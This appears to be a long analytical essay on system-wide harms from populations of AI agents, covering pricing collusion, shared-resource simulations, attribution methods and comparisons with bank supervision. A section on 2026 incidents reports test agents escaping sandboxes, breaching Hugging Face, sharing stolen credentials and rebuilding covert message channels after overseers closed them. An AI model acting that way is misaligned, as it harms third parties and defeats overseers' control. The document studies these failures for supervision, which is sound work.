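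This fragility may not last as models improve. When Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, two patient agents settled on prices 57 per cent above the competitive level. The markup fell only to 36 per cent when the agents had different time horizons, and to 42 per cent when they had unequal data. These figures come from five runs per condition.

Adding sellers does not reliably prevent this either. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four companies. Markets made up entirely of Claude agents captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, compared with 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, so they overcharged customers and lost sales. That looks more like incompetence than a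 harmful pattern among agents that work well.

### Is it the interaction or the shared model?

Two copies of one model might charge a high price simply because they share a habit of doing so, which would be common exposure. As with the warehouse, stopping the copies from interacting or using a mix of models would test for this.

Bichler and colleagues nearly removed the interaction between pricing agents. Agents that saw their rivals' full price history and set a new price each round kept prices high, even when the products were identical and the cheaper seller took every sale. Agents that saw only summaries of their own results, and updated their prices less often, moved towards the competitive price. Of all the single changes tried, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered prices the most. Results varied widely between runs. Some interaction also remained, because an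 agent's own sales still gave it information about its rival.

In Lee's experiment, markets that mixed models from different companies were no less collusive overall than single-model markets. Adding Gemini agents, which opened with the highest prices, made a mixed market more collusive than the single-model markets of the models in it. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Together, the two studies suggest that the high prices depend more on how the agents interact than on whether they share a model.

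They also show that testing a model before release isn't enough to predict the prices it will set, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on what information the deployer gives it and which rivals it faces.

The best evidence from real markets concerns older pricing software. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024), which found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Testing a single station could not have revealed that effect. Another study found patterns among repricing programs on Amazon that were consistent with tacit collusion, meaning collusion without an agreement.

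Companies have also started to use generative AI for pricing. Fish and colleagues mention Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. They also cite research finding that profit margins grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but better pricing could explain this without collusion. Keppo and colleagues said in January 2026 that such systems were too new to have produced public data at scale. High prices among interacting language-model agents are therefore well established in simulations but not yet in real markets.

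### Agents that share a resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a lake, a pasture or an environment that their factories pollute. In the lake version, five agents decide each month how much fish to catch and then discuss it. The simulation lasts 12 months or until the fish run out.

Suppose the lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles by the next, up to a maximum of 100 tons. Five agents can then take 10 tons each every month indefinitely. If each takes 12 instead, the extra 2 tons looks harmless in the first month, when they leave 40 tons, which grow to 80. The same catch in the second month leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but the lake has only 40, so they empty it.

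In the original study, most models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best one succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The researchers attributed this largely to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of the group's actions. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did helped considerably. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) found that large models could sustain the resource with or without this prompt, while smaller ones needed it.

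These collapses are weaker evidence for emergent harm than they first appear. An agent that can't work out that the fish are running out isn't pursuing its goal competently, since even a selfish owner would want fish next month. Individual agents' mistakes therefore explain much of the failure, and better models have already reduced it. The trend in pricing is less encouraging, because the same foresight helps sellers keep prices high.

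GovSim also makes cooperation unusually easy. A few agents meet every month, talk freely and can see the lake recover. Among thousands of agents that never meet again, a competent agent might understand the problem and still take too much, because holding back would only leave more for the others. The GovSim experiments don't test this. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the relationships between agents, but uses teams of only three or five. Its models include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, which are well behind the best available today.

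### Conventions and collective bias

Conventions are harder to trace to any individual agent. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a list, rewarding pairs that picked the same name and penalizing pairs that didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and wasn't told it belonged to a larger population. Groups of 24 to 200 agents nevertheless settled on a single name.

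The groups also favoured some names over others, even when individual agents had shown no preference in their first choice. Ashery and colleagues trace this collective bias to the different memories that agents build up as they interact.

An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose agents start by choosing names A and B equally often. After a match, they keep their choice. After a mismatch, an agent that chose A switches 60 per cent of the time, and an agent that chose B switches 50 per cent of the time. If x is the share choosing B, each round changes that share by

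0.6 × x(1 − x) − 0.5 × x(1 − x) = 0.1 × x(1 − x)

The term x(1 − x) appears twice because every mismatch involves one agent of each kind. The share choosing B rises from 50 to 52.5 per cent after one round and passes 90 per cent after about 22 rounds. A test of each agent's first choice would find no bias.

An examiner might find it with a more thorough test, such as giving a single agent the memory of a failed match and measuring how often the agent switched. But the examiner would have to know which memories matter, and these come from the population's history. The example is also a mixed case in the earlier classification, because it needs a shared tendency as well as interaction. If half the agents ran on a model with the opposite tendency, the drift would cancel out.

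The experiment was harmless because it doesn't matter which name wins. A convention would do harm only if it had consequences, for example if recruitment agents settled on a style of CV that shut out good applicants. So far the evidence comes from simulations with models that are now old. Ashery and colleagues also found that a small committed minority could switch a population to a different convention, so an attacker might be able to choose which convention a population adopts.

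### Would a stricter rule make these individual failures?

A critic could object that these harms look emergent only because the standards for individual agents are too loose. A sound pricing agent should not collude, and a sound fishing agent should take only its fair share. If the standards included those rules, the harm would count as a failure by whichever agent broke them.

Whether the agents in the pricing experiments met the standard for individual sellers depends on what "do not collude" means. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) explains that in the United States and many other jurisdictions, sellers are liable for collusion only if they communicated. The agents never communicated, so if the individual standard is the legal one, they all met it and the high prices are emergent.

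Instructions in ordinary language can reduce collusion, but they don't work reliably. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient agents cut their prices almost to cost. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, warned DeepSeek agents that someone was monitoring the market. The average price fell from 0.57 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

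Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found no reliable benefit from a written ban on collusion in a market where agents choose how much of each product to supply. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) had found that agents in such markets divide the products between them. A well-meaning merchant also can't rely on asking the model whether it will collude. Fish and colleagues show ChatGPT assuring a user that it won't help sellers collude, although models from the same family kept prices high in their experiment.

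Penalties worked better. In Garra's experiment, reducing the agents' profits when prices stayed high lowered the average to 0.08, though the experiment had only seven runs per condition. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cut severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6 per cent by having a separate program enforce sanctions. Both penalties depended on conditions in the whole market as well as on each agent's conduct.

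Agents may break a rule without the violation explaining the harm. The critic is right if, and only if, there is a rule that an agent can follow using only what it can observe and control, and that prevents the harm if every agent follows it.

Economists have come close to finding one for prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposed judging each seller by its "calibrated regret", which is roughly how much more it could have earned by consistently replacing some of its prices with others, taking its rivals' prices as given. In the example of the two shops, an agent that charges 4 when its rival charges 4 earns 15 but could have earned 20, so its regret is 5 a day and it fails. The measure ignores the prospect of retaliation, so that prospect is no defence. In the models studied so far, prices become competitive if both sellers keep their regret close to zero.

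An auditor can estimate this regret from one seller's own data. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that the test also catches sellers whose algorithms simply make mistakes, which is useful if the aim is to protect customers rather than to prove intent.

Its main weakness is that the auditor may not know the seller's costs. Hartline and colleagues show that some algorithms that keep prices high would pass if the auditor overestimated the seller's costs. In the shop example, the agent would pass if the auditor believed its unit cost was 2 instead of 1, because it would then appear to earn 10 whether it matched its rival or undercut it.

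The guarantee also requires both sellers to comply. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when only one does. The other seller can ignore its rival and pick prices at random from a fixed, mostly high range. The compliant seller's best reply is to charge slightly less than those high prices, so prices stay high and both sellers profit. A regulator could still blame the seller that failed the test. But the other seller's compliance did not protect customers, and nobody could have predicted the outcome by examining the compliant seller alone.

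Vaguer rules can penalize the wrong agent. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents kept the price high while their rivals charged a few cents less and took more of the sales. Of the three models that sustained high prices, Gemini earned the least and DeepSeek the most. A rule against leading prices upwards would therefore punish the agent that gained least from it. Banning agents from profiting from high prices would instead punish them for undercutting.

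The fishing rule fails in a simpler way. If each agent may take no more than 10 tons a month, five agents that follow the rule can never empty the lake, and any collapse is the fault of an agent that took more. If a sixth agent arrives and follows the same rule, the total catch rises to 60 tons a month, and the lake runs short in the third month even though no agent broke the rule. How much each agent can safely catch depends on how many others are fishing, which no agent controls and some may not be able to observe.

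The philosopher Donald Regan found a similar problem in ethics. Two people each have a button. The result is worth 10 if both press, 6 if neither does, and nothing if only one does. If neither presses, each has made the best choice given what the other is doing, but they miss the better result. A rule of always pressing produces 10 if both follow it and nothing if only one does. Regan's solution, which *Co-operative Utilitarianism* summarises, is for each person to find out who else is willing and able to co-operate, and then do their part in the best plan for that group. An AI agent could follow this advice only if it could tell which other agents would co-operate.

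Conventions are a difficult case because an agent that adopts its partners' name for something is doing what it should, and one that refuses will keep failing to match them. To avoid a harmful convention, an agent would have to know which convention the population was moving toward and trust the others to change their behavior too.

Whether a harm is emergent therefore depends on the standard set for each agent. If each boat's limit were 50 tons divided by the number of boats, the sixth boat's arrival would do no damage unless somebody broke the rule. But agents can follow that rule only if they know how many boats there are, which on a large lake requires someone to count them.

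## Can an investigator tell the causes apart?

The tests for classifying a harm involve changing one feature of a situation and judging whether the harm would still happen. After a real event, an investigator knows only what did happen, and often has only totals, such as how many agents failed each day. Totals are a poor guide to the cause, because agents' behaviour is correlated whether they share a weakness, pass on faults or react to one another.

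For example, if the average order at the warehouse rose by 10 units in one week, three explanations would fit equally well. A shared misreading could have added 10 units to every order. It could also have added only 5, if each agent then raised its order by half of the average increase, since 5 / (1 − 0.5) = 10. Or a false notice could have led half the agents to order 20 extra units each.

### The reflection problem

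Economists know this difficulty from research on schools and neighbourhoods, where people in the same group tend to behave alike. Manski (1993) called it the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. However long they watched, someone who knew nothing about mirrors couldn't tell whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

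Members of a group may behave alike because they respond to each other, which Manski calls an endogenous effect, or because they have similar characteristics and circumstances, which he calls a correlated effect. A flaw in a shared foundation model produces a correlated effect. Contagion and mutual reaction are both endogenous effects, so an investigator who rules out a shared flaw still has to separate those two.

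Nagaraj and Lee argue that the same problem applies to agent populations and that more data of the same kind won't solve it. Data are also scarce, since a supervisor may have seen at most one population-wide failure.

Some kinds of variation do help. In an earlier draft of the 1993 paper, Manski (1991) worked out when data on behaviour can show how strongly people respond to their group. In an example with two warehouses, a local festival makes a shop's agent order 10 extra units, and every agent also adds half the average increase at its own warehouse.

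- At the first warehouse, a tenth of the shops have a festival. The average order rises by 2 units, and shops without a festival order 1 extra.
- At the second, half the shops have a festival. The average rises by 10 units, and shops without a festival order 5 extra.

If agents ignored each other, shops without a festival would order nothing extra at either warehouse. The difference between 1 and 5 therefore shows how agents react to each other. The comparison fails if festivals affect either all of a warehouse's shops or none of them, because a warehouse with a festival then has no festival-free shops to compare. It also fails if both warehouses have the same share of shops with festivals, and it misleads if the warehouses differ in some other way that affects orders.

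When the data fit more than one answer, Manski recommends reporting a range. If logs showed that agents pass on between none and half of the average increase, the shared error behind a 10-unit rise would be between 5 and 10 units. That range might be enough to decide whether to withdraw an update.

### Two estimates of the same risk

Nagaraj and Lee propose another check, borrowed from bank stress tests. A bottom-up estimate compares the harm each agent could do with the harm its controls could prevent or reverse, then adds up the results. A top-down estimate predicts total harm from a few facts about the whole population, such as how many agents share a model, how often attackers target them and how many steps they take between human checks. The prediction is based on how those facts related to past incidents.

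Nagaraj and Lee prove that the best possible top-down estimate always matches the bottom-up one only if those facts capture everything that affects the risk. Otherwise, the unexplained variation measures what those facts leave out.

They illustrate this with a simulation. R-squared is the share of the variation in the bottom-up estimate that the top-down facts explain. Three observable facts contributed a variance of 1.74, and random noise contributed 0.09:

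R² = 1.74 / (1.74 + 0.09) = 0.95

They then added a hidden factor with a variance of 1.44, which the top-down estimate could not take into account:

R² = 1.74 / (1.74 + 0.09 + 1.44) = 0.53

An investigator can tell from the drop that the top-down estimate is missing something, but not what is missing. In the simulation, it was a hidden shared weakness that Nagaraj and Lee had built in. In a real population, a route for contagion or an ability that nobody had listed could leave the same gap.

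Agreement between the top-down and bottom-up estimates doesn't prove safety either, because both could be too low. This could happen if the people who listed the agents' abilities and links overlooked the same channel as the people who chose the top-down facts. The theorem excludes this possibility because it treats the bottom-up estimate as the true risk.

Nagaraj and Lee suggest a test for one channel, interaction between agents. An analyst adds the average number of agents that each agent can message to the top-down facts, then checks whether predictions improve on data not used for fitting. This requires several populations, or one whose links have changed, because the average is constant within a fixed population. An improvement would suggest that interaction matters. A lack of improvement would mean little, partly because the populations whose agents message each other most may also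 be those whose agents most often share a model.

### Changing one thing at a time

Experiments can provide better evidence than totals, but they need more records and more co-operation.

| Change | What it can show | Records and access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the event without one agent | Whether the harm needed that agent | Logs from every agent, the saved state of their tools and surroundings, and permission to run the models again |
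| Swap some models but keep the links | Whether the harm needed a shared model | The same records, the deployers' prompts, and comparable models |
| Change who may message whom | Whether the harm needed interaction | A map of every channel, including shared files and data, and authority to close them |
| Release an update in stages | Whether the update causes failures, and whether they spread | Each agent's model version and links, the times of failures, and the developer's co-operation |

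*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents a tool for making the first two changes with a single agent. The tool returns to one step of a run, samples the agent's decision again or replaces the model, and lets the agent continue. Models choose partly at random, so the tool repeats this many times and compares how often the bad outcome occurs. On a benchmark that Shah cites, the best method for finding the responsible step by reading the log succeeded only about 14 per cent of the time. Shah's tool found the right step in artificial cases with a known answer, but it doesn't cover cases where the tools the agent uses have real side effects, such as payments.

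Replaying a population is harder. To remove one agent's influence, the investigator has to go back to a point before that agent acted and rerun all the others. Deleting its messages from the log isn't enough, because its orders also lowered the stock level that the other agents saw.

The restored copy also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 situations in which tools sometimes failed at random and restored each one several times. The copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent. The saved files had left out the position in the stream of random numbers that decided when a tool failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved that too, every copy matched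 the original.

An investigator should therefore compare an unedited replay with the real event before changing anything. It is unclear how much such mismatches matter in practice, since this test used a fixed program instead of a language model and the final results never changed. An exact match may be impossible with commercial models. Shah notes that models running on a company's servers can answer the same input differently, even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

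Removing one agent or message at a time can also miss the cause, for example when either of two false notices could have started a panic alone. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that corrects pairs of messages as well as single ones. In 90 simulated failures, it found every smallest set of corrections that would have prevented the failure. Correcting single messages never worked when two needed correcting.

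The method used by Li and colleagues depended on complete records. When they hid 10 per cent of the links between messages, the share of failures it fully solved fell from 100 to 55 per cent. If one deployer in ten refused to hand over its logs, the share could fall at least as far. The method also needs a correct version of each message, and it does not test combinations larger than pairs. A population of 1,000 agents has 499,500 pairs.

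This kind of search would not find a culprit for the early orders, because removing any one or two of the 1,000 agents would leave the shortage almost unchanged. The investigator would have to change something for the whole group, for example by hiding the stock level.

Swapping models is a group-wide change, but its results are easy to misread. If the harm continues after half the agents move to another company's model, the cause may be interaction, or the second model may have the same weakness. If the harm stops, the first model may have had a flaw, or the second may react less to other agents. Combining the swap with a change in who may message whom helps tell the causes apart. Nagaraj and Lee recommend changing messaging permissions because this affects interaction directly and leaves the models alone.

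Staged updates may be the most practical of the four, since developers often release software gradually. In a hypothetical case, a developer updates 500 of 1,000 agents, chosen at random. Of the other 500, half exchange messages with updated agents and half have no contact with them. A week later, 12 per cent of the updated agents have failed, compared with 6 per cent of the agents in contact with them and 1 per cent of the isolated ones. The update evidently causes failures, and contact with updated agents seems to raise the failure rate by 5 percentage points even among agents that never received it.

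An investigator would still have to check whether the agents that failed through contact had met their individual standards to tell contagion from emergent harm. The comparison assumes that agents with contacts are otherwise like those without. If customers could choose to update early, the two halves might have differed from the start.

### Dividing up a joint harm

Once an investigator knows that several agents contributed to a harm, people will want to know how much each contributed. Adrian and Brunnermeier developed a well-known measure for banks, called CoVaR. It builds on value at risk, the loss that a system exceeds only on its worst days, for example the worst 5 per cent. CoVaR is the system's value at risk when a particular institution is in distress. If the system's value at risk is 100 when the institution is in its normal state and 160 when it is in distress, the institution's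 contribution is 60.

CoVaR measures how failures occur together, so the reflection problem applies to it too. If a bad update stops 1,000 agents at once, each has a large CoVaR contribution, even though removing any one would still leave 999 failures.

The Shapley value, from game theory, relies on hypothetical changes instead. It is the harm a participant adds on joining the group, averaged over every possible order of joining. If two agents cause no harm alone but a harm of 10 together, the first to join adds 0 and the second adds 10, so each agent's share is 5 on average across the two orders. Removing one agent at a time would instead attribute 10 to each, or 20 in total for a harm of 10.

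Shah tested the Shapley value on an artificial run that failed only if two particular steps out of three both went wrong. The estimated shares of the failure were 0.44 and 0.45 for those two steps and almost nothing for the third. The number of combinations to calculate grows quickly with the size of the group. Twenty agents form more than a million, so investigators would have to estimate the shares from a sample.

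Equal shares also don't show whether stopping one agent would have prevented the harm. Suppose either agent alone would cause a harm of 10, and the two together still cause only 10. Whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each share is 5, just as it is when the harm requires both agents. Stopping one agent would prevent the harm if both were required, but not if either were enough. When Li and colleagues used Shapley values to choose which messages to correct, the method selected two even where correcting one would have been enough.

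An agent can have a share of the causation without being at fault, because fault depends on the standard that applied to the agent, and the Shapley value is calculated without it. One agent might post a correct stock count, and another might misread it and order ten times too much. Neither would have caused the shortage alone, so each has a share of 5, but only the second did anything wrong. In the early-orders story, all 1,000 agents have a share and none is at fault.

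The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. If the harm of 10 also required the warehouse to publish its stock level, counting the warehouse as a third participant would cut each agent's share from 5 to 3.3. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that such failures tend to have several plausible explanations rather than a single root cause. A regulator that wanted to charge owners in proportion to their agents' shares would have to decide in advance which participants to count.

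### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, installed new trading software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that the new software accidentally switched on. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. In 75 stocks, its trades made up over a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent.

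Knight's failure was isolated, but it had effects across the market. Its system would have flooded the market with orders even if every other trader had been human. The fault wasn't a common exposure even within Knight, since the seven updated servers worked properly.

It is less certain how much of the price movement came from other firms' programs reacting to Knight's orders. To find out, an investigator would have to simulate the morning's trading with those programs responding differently, which requires the programs as well as the exchanges' trade records. The result would change the estimate of how much those reactions amplified the damage, but not the finding that one firm's error started it.

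### The AI testing incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported such disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) covered a similar case that Google confirmed. Anthropic described four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real.

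Nothing in these disclosures suggests that the agents depended on each other, so the failures look isolated but similar. Their similarity raises Manski's question about correlated effects. The companies may train their models in ways that produce the same weakness, or they may have made similar mistakes in setting up tests. Running several companies' models through the same faulty test would help separate these explanations.

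An incident that OpenAI described in an August 2026 technical report did involve interaction. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws, with each agent in its own sealed environment. The agents found that they could leave notes for each other in Artifactory, a shared store of software packages. They used a flaw in Artifactory to get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find answers to their test. One agent shared the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users with the others, and agents eventually ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 took part in the attack, according to Shivam (2026).

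This case is best classed as a mix of common exposure and contagion. The agents ran on only two models, both from OpenAI, and one of them accounted for most of the activity. OpenAI found that training had rewarded that model for probing its surroundings and that it had learned to use improvised channels. Credentials and techniques then passed from agent to agent. The harm wasn't emergent, because breaking into another company's servers violates any reasonable standard for an individual agent.

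How much the agents needed each other is less clear. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes goals that no agent could have achieved alone. But OpenAI reports that two agents independently took control of the machine hosting their test environment, and that one of them went on to reach the internet. So a single agent might have done some of the damage. Investigators can find out by giving the same models the same tasks but no way to leave notes.

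An investigator who closes the known channels between agents can't assume that the agents have stopped interacting. In early July, after agents had overloaded Artifactory, OpenAI took the affected copy offline and removed the shared password from new tests. By 8 July, agents had rebuilt the message board by writing notes in folder names.

OpenAI also blames impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. These figures don't establish how impossible tasks led to the attack. Agents may have looked for help because they were stuck, or hard tasks may have kept them running long enough to find the board. Giving agents the same tasks with different time limits would separate these two explanations.

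Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but the investigators say their scope began on 26 June. Neither period includes May, when the agents left their first notes. METR, the research organisation where two of the three investigators work, wants future investigations to trace misbehaviour to the training that reinforced it. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

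## Where does the comparison with banking break down?

Bank supervisors built the macroprudential approach around things that agents lack, such as capital and a licence. Each missing feature might mean only that supervisors of agents need other tools, or it might mean that the distinction between microprudential and macroprudential supervision doesn't apply to agents. Crockett said that this distinction rests on objectives and on how outcomes come about, and has "less to do with the instruments". On that view, a difference between banks and agents makes the distinction inapplicable only if it means that checking each agent would be enough to keep the whole system sound.

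### Agents have no capital

Capital works because it is measured in the same unit as the losses it absorbs. A bank with 100 of capital that loses 30 has 70 left, whether the loss came from mortgages, fraud or a bad trade.

Nagaraj and Lee argue that harms from agents have no common unit. One session with a customer-service agent might leak a password, send money to the wrong account and break a consumer-protection rule, and there is no accepted way to add these up into a single loss. Courts and insurers do price such harms, so a common unit is possible. But Nagaraj and Lee point out that anyone who sets the conversion rates is making a value judgement, which is then hidden in what looks like a technical constant.

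What protects people from agents is containment, which covers controls such as human review, the ability to reverse an action, limits on permissions and kill switches. These aren't interchangeable, since a team that reviews payments can't undo a data leak. They also don't add up as capital does. Suppose a bank could lose 80 in a very bad year and its supervisor will tolerate 10 of uncovered loss. The bank needs 70 of capital, and each unit covers one unit of loss. Now suppose an agent's worst-case harm is also 80, and each team of reviewers catches half of what the other teams miss. Three teams bring the harm down to 10, but the first removes 40 and the third only 10. In the simplest version of Nagaraj and Lee's model, the general rule is

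units of control needed = ln(harm without control / tolerated harm) / strength of each unit

With a strength of ln 2, which means that each unit halves the harm, this gives ln 8 / ln 2, or 3.

A supervisor therefore can't set one ratio for every agent, as Basel III does for banks. It has to set a limit for each kind of harm, and more than one combination of controls may meet those limits. For a single kind of harm, such as leaked records, the top-down method still works, because the supervisor can cap the total leaked in the worst weeks and divide that cap among deployers.

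AI agents have no equivalent of bank capital, so it matters more that their supervisors know what causes a harm. Capital absorbs losses whatever their cause, so it gives a bank some protection even when its supervisor misunderstands the risk. Containment works against only some kinds of failure. A supervisor who mistakes a flaw in a shared model for contagion will order barriers between agents, which won't prevent the harm.

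### Harm that nobody can undo

Unlike a financial loss, which later income can make up, the leak of a medical file can't be undone. Nagaraj and Lee give a way to tell in advance whether reviewing and reversing a single agent's actions could ever be enough. In their invented example, an agent can take an irreversible action that costs at least $50,000, and under the worst attack they consider, it does so in about 0.6 per cent of sessions. Over the worst 1 per cent of sessions, that action alone costs an average of at least about $30,000, while the owner will accept an average of only $2,500. No amount of checking afterwards can bring the loss down to that limit, so the owner has to make the action unavailable to the agent.

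Their Theorem 2.11 extends this to a population. A share g of the agents is exposed to a common shock, which happens with probability p. During the shock, each exposed agent takes an irreversible action of cost θ with probability φ. At other times, and for agents that aren't exposed, the probability is only φ₀. Prevention of strength c, between 0 and 1, removes that fraction of the extra probability. In a large population, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

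floor = θ × φ₀ + θ × g × (φ − φ₀) × (1 − c) × p / (1 − τ)

where τ is 0.95 for the worst 5 per cent of cases, as before. With θ = 1, φ = 0.5, φ₀ = 0.01, p = 0.03, every agent exposed and no prevention, the floor is 0.01 + 0.49 × 0.6, or 0.304. Neither the number of agents nor the quality of detection after the act appears in the formula. Halving the exposed share lowers the floor to 0.157, and so does prevention of strength 0.5.

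The result depends on the assumption that review can't stop the act in time, which makes it almost true by definition that detection doesn't help. The theorem's real contribution is to show how large the floor is and that adding agents doesn't lower it.

Nagaraj and Lee accept that review can partly replace prevention if it can block some of the dangerous acts. If reviewers in the example blocked 90 per cent of them, the floor would fall to about 0.03. But a shock that hits every agent may also overwhelm the reviewers. If they blocked 90 per cent on ordinary days but only half during a shock, the floor would be about 0.15.

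Detection can also do more good than the theorem allows, because the model leaves out the passage of time. Suppose a bad update makes 1,000 agents delete customer files at random moments over 24 hours. If someone notices the first deletions and withdraws the update within an hour, about 40 agents will have deleted files, but the withdrawal will prevent the other 960 from doing so.

The exposed share is harder to control when agents can persuade each other, because one agent may convince another that a dangerous act is authorised, which exposes the second agent too. If 5 per cent of agents are exposed at the start, Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives a final share of about 17 per cent when each exposed agent persuades 0.8 others on average, and about 44 per cent when each persuades 1.2. Limiting which agents may write to each other is therefore a third way to lower the floor.

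When harm can't be reversed, supervisors focus more on preventing losses than on absorbing them, but checking agents individually still isn't enough. A microprudential supervisor could order deployers to remove a dangerous permission, but how strict the order should be depends on how many other agents have the same weakness. The difference from banking is also smaller than it looks, because banking has irreversible losses too. Capital can rescue a bank, but it can't restore output already lost in a recession.

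### What is there to license?

A bank needs a licence, and its supervisor can list every bank in the country. An agent is a model with instructions and permissions, and its deployer can copy, change or withdraw it in seconds. Changing one setting can make an agent far more dangerous, even though its name and model in any official list would stay the same. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful action at each step. If a person checks its work every 10 steps, the chance of harm before the next check is about 0.1 per cent. If the deployer moves the check to every 1,000 steps, the chance rises to 9.5 per cent.

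Nagaraj and Lee propose a register that ranks agents by how long they work unchecked, how reversible their actions are and how much they can reach. For a population, the register also records which models, prompts, tools and passwords the agents share. When a shared model changes, every agent built on it needs a new assessment.

A firm can keep such a register of its own agents. A national one is harder, but an exact count of agents is less important. The common-shock result doesn't depend on the number of agents, and a deployer who splits one agent's work among 100 copies raises the count without necessarily increasing the harm they can do. A supervisor mostly needs to know how much important work depends on each model. A few large developers could supply part of this information, though they often don't know what customers use their models for. Firms can also run downloadable models without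 the developer having any record of it.

Even good totals would leave out the links between agents. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) made the same criticism of the standard indicators of financial soundness, which were largely sums of firm-level figures and did not show how risks were distributed or how participants might affect one another.

The same model may also serve banks, hospitals and shops, which have different regulators. In *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) describe a similar problem within finance, where authorities collect data separately and share little of it. In 2008, nobody had an overview of the market for structured credit, the repackaged loans at the centre of that year's crisis.

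The difficulty of counting agents is a more serious obstacle than the lack of capital, because nobody can divide a permitted total among agents without knowing who runs them. This limits what a macroprudential supervisor could do about joint failures, but doesn't make them less likely.

### What counts as the worst outcome?

Macroprudential policy for banks ultimately aims to avoid lost economic output. Agent populations have no agreed equivalent. Suppose a failure of one model costs shops $50 million in sales and hurts nobody, while a failure of another costs hospitals $2 million and injures 20 patients. The hospital failure is worse if society values avoiding an injury at more than $2.4 million; below that, the shop failure is worse. Until somebody chooses a value, a supervisor can't say which model needs the stricter standard.

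Banking has only partly solved this problem. Economists can estimate lost output after a crisis, but supervisors need a target beforehand, and Danielsson and Uthemann observe that such a target is hard to state except in abstract terms such as "ensure financial stability". In a severe crisis, political leaders take over because only they have the legitimacy to change laws or move large amounts of money between groups. Choosing between sales and injuries requires the same kind of legitimacy.

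The comparison with banking can also mislead people about what needs protection. Supervisors try to keep the financial system running because the economy depends on it for credit and payments. Nobody has a similar reason to preserve a population of agents for its own sake. If every restocking agent stopped working but shop staff could place the orders, customers might not notice. The loss that matters is to what the agents act on, such as food supplies, deposits or medical care. Crockett's definition still applies, because it concerns costs to the economy rather than to the banks, but a supervisor may then have to define system-wide harm separately for each sector.

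### Too few failures to learn from

System-wide failures are rare, which makes their probability hard to estimate. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has a systemic banking crisis one year in 43. For agent populations, there may be one system-wide failure on record or none.

A record without system-wide failures is weak evidence that the risk is low. If the risk were 63 per cent a year, there would be a one in 20 chance of going three years without a failure. By the same standard, 43 years without one would rule out only risks above about 7 per cent a year, and the early years would involve models that nobody uses any more.

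The few crises on record are also poor guides to the next one. They share broad causes, such as too much borrowing, but Danielsson and Uthemann argue that the details differ each time and that supervisors learn which data they needed only once a crisis has begun. New rules then change how firms behave, which makes the old data even less relevant.

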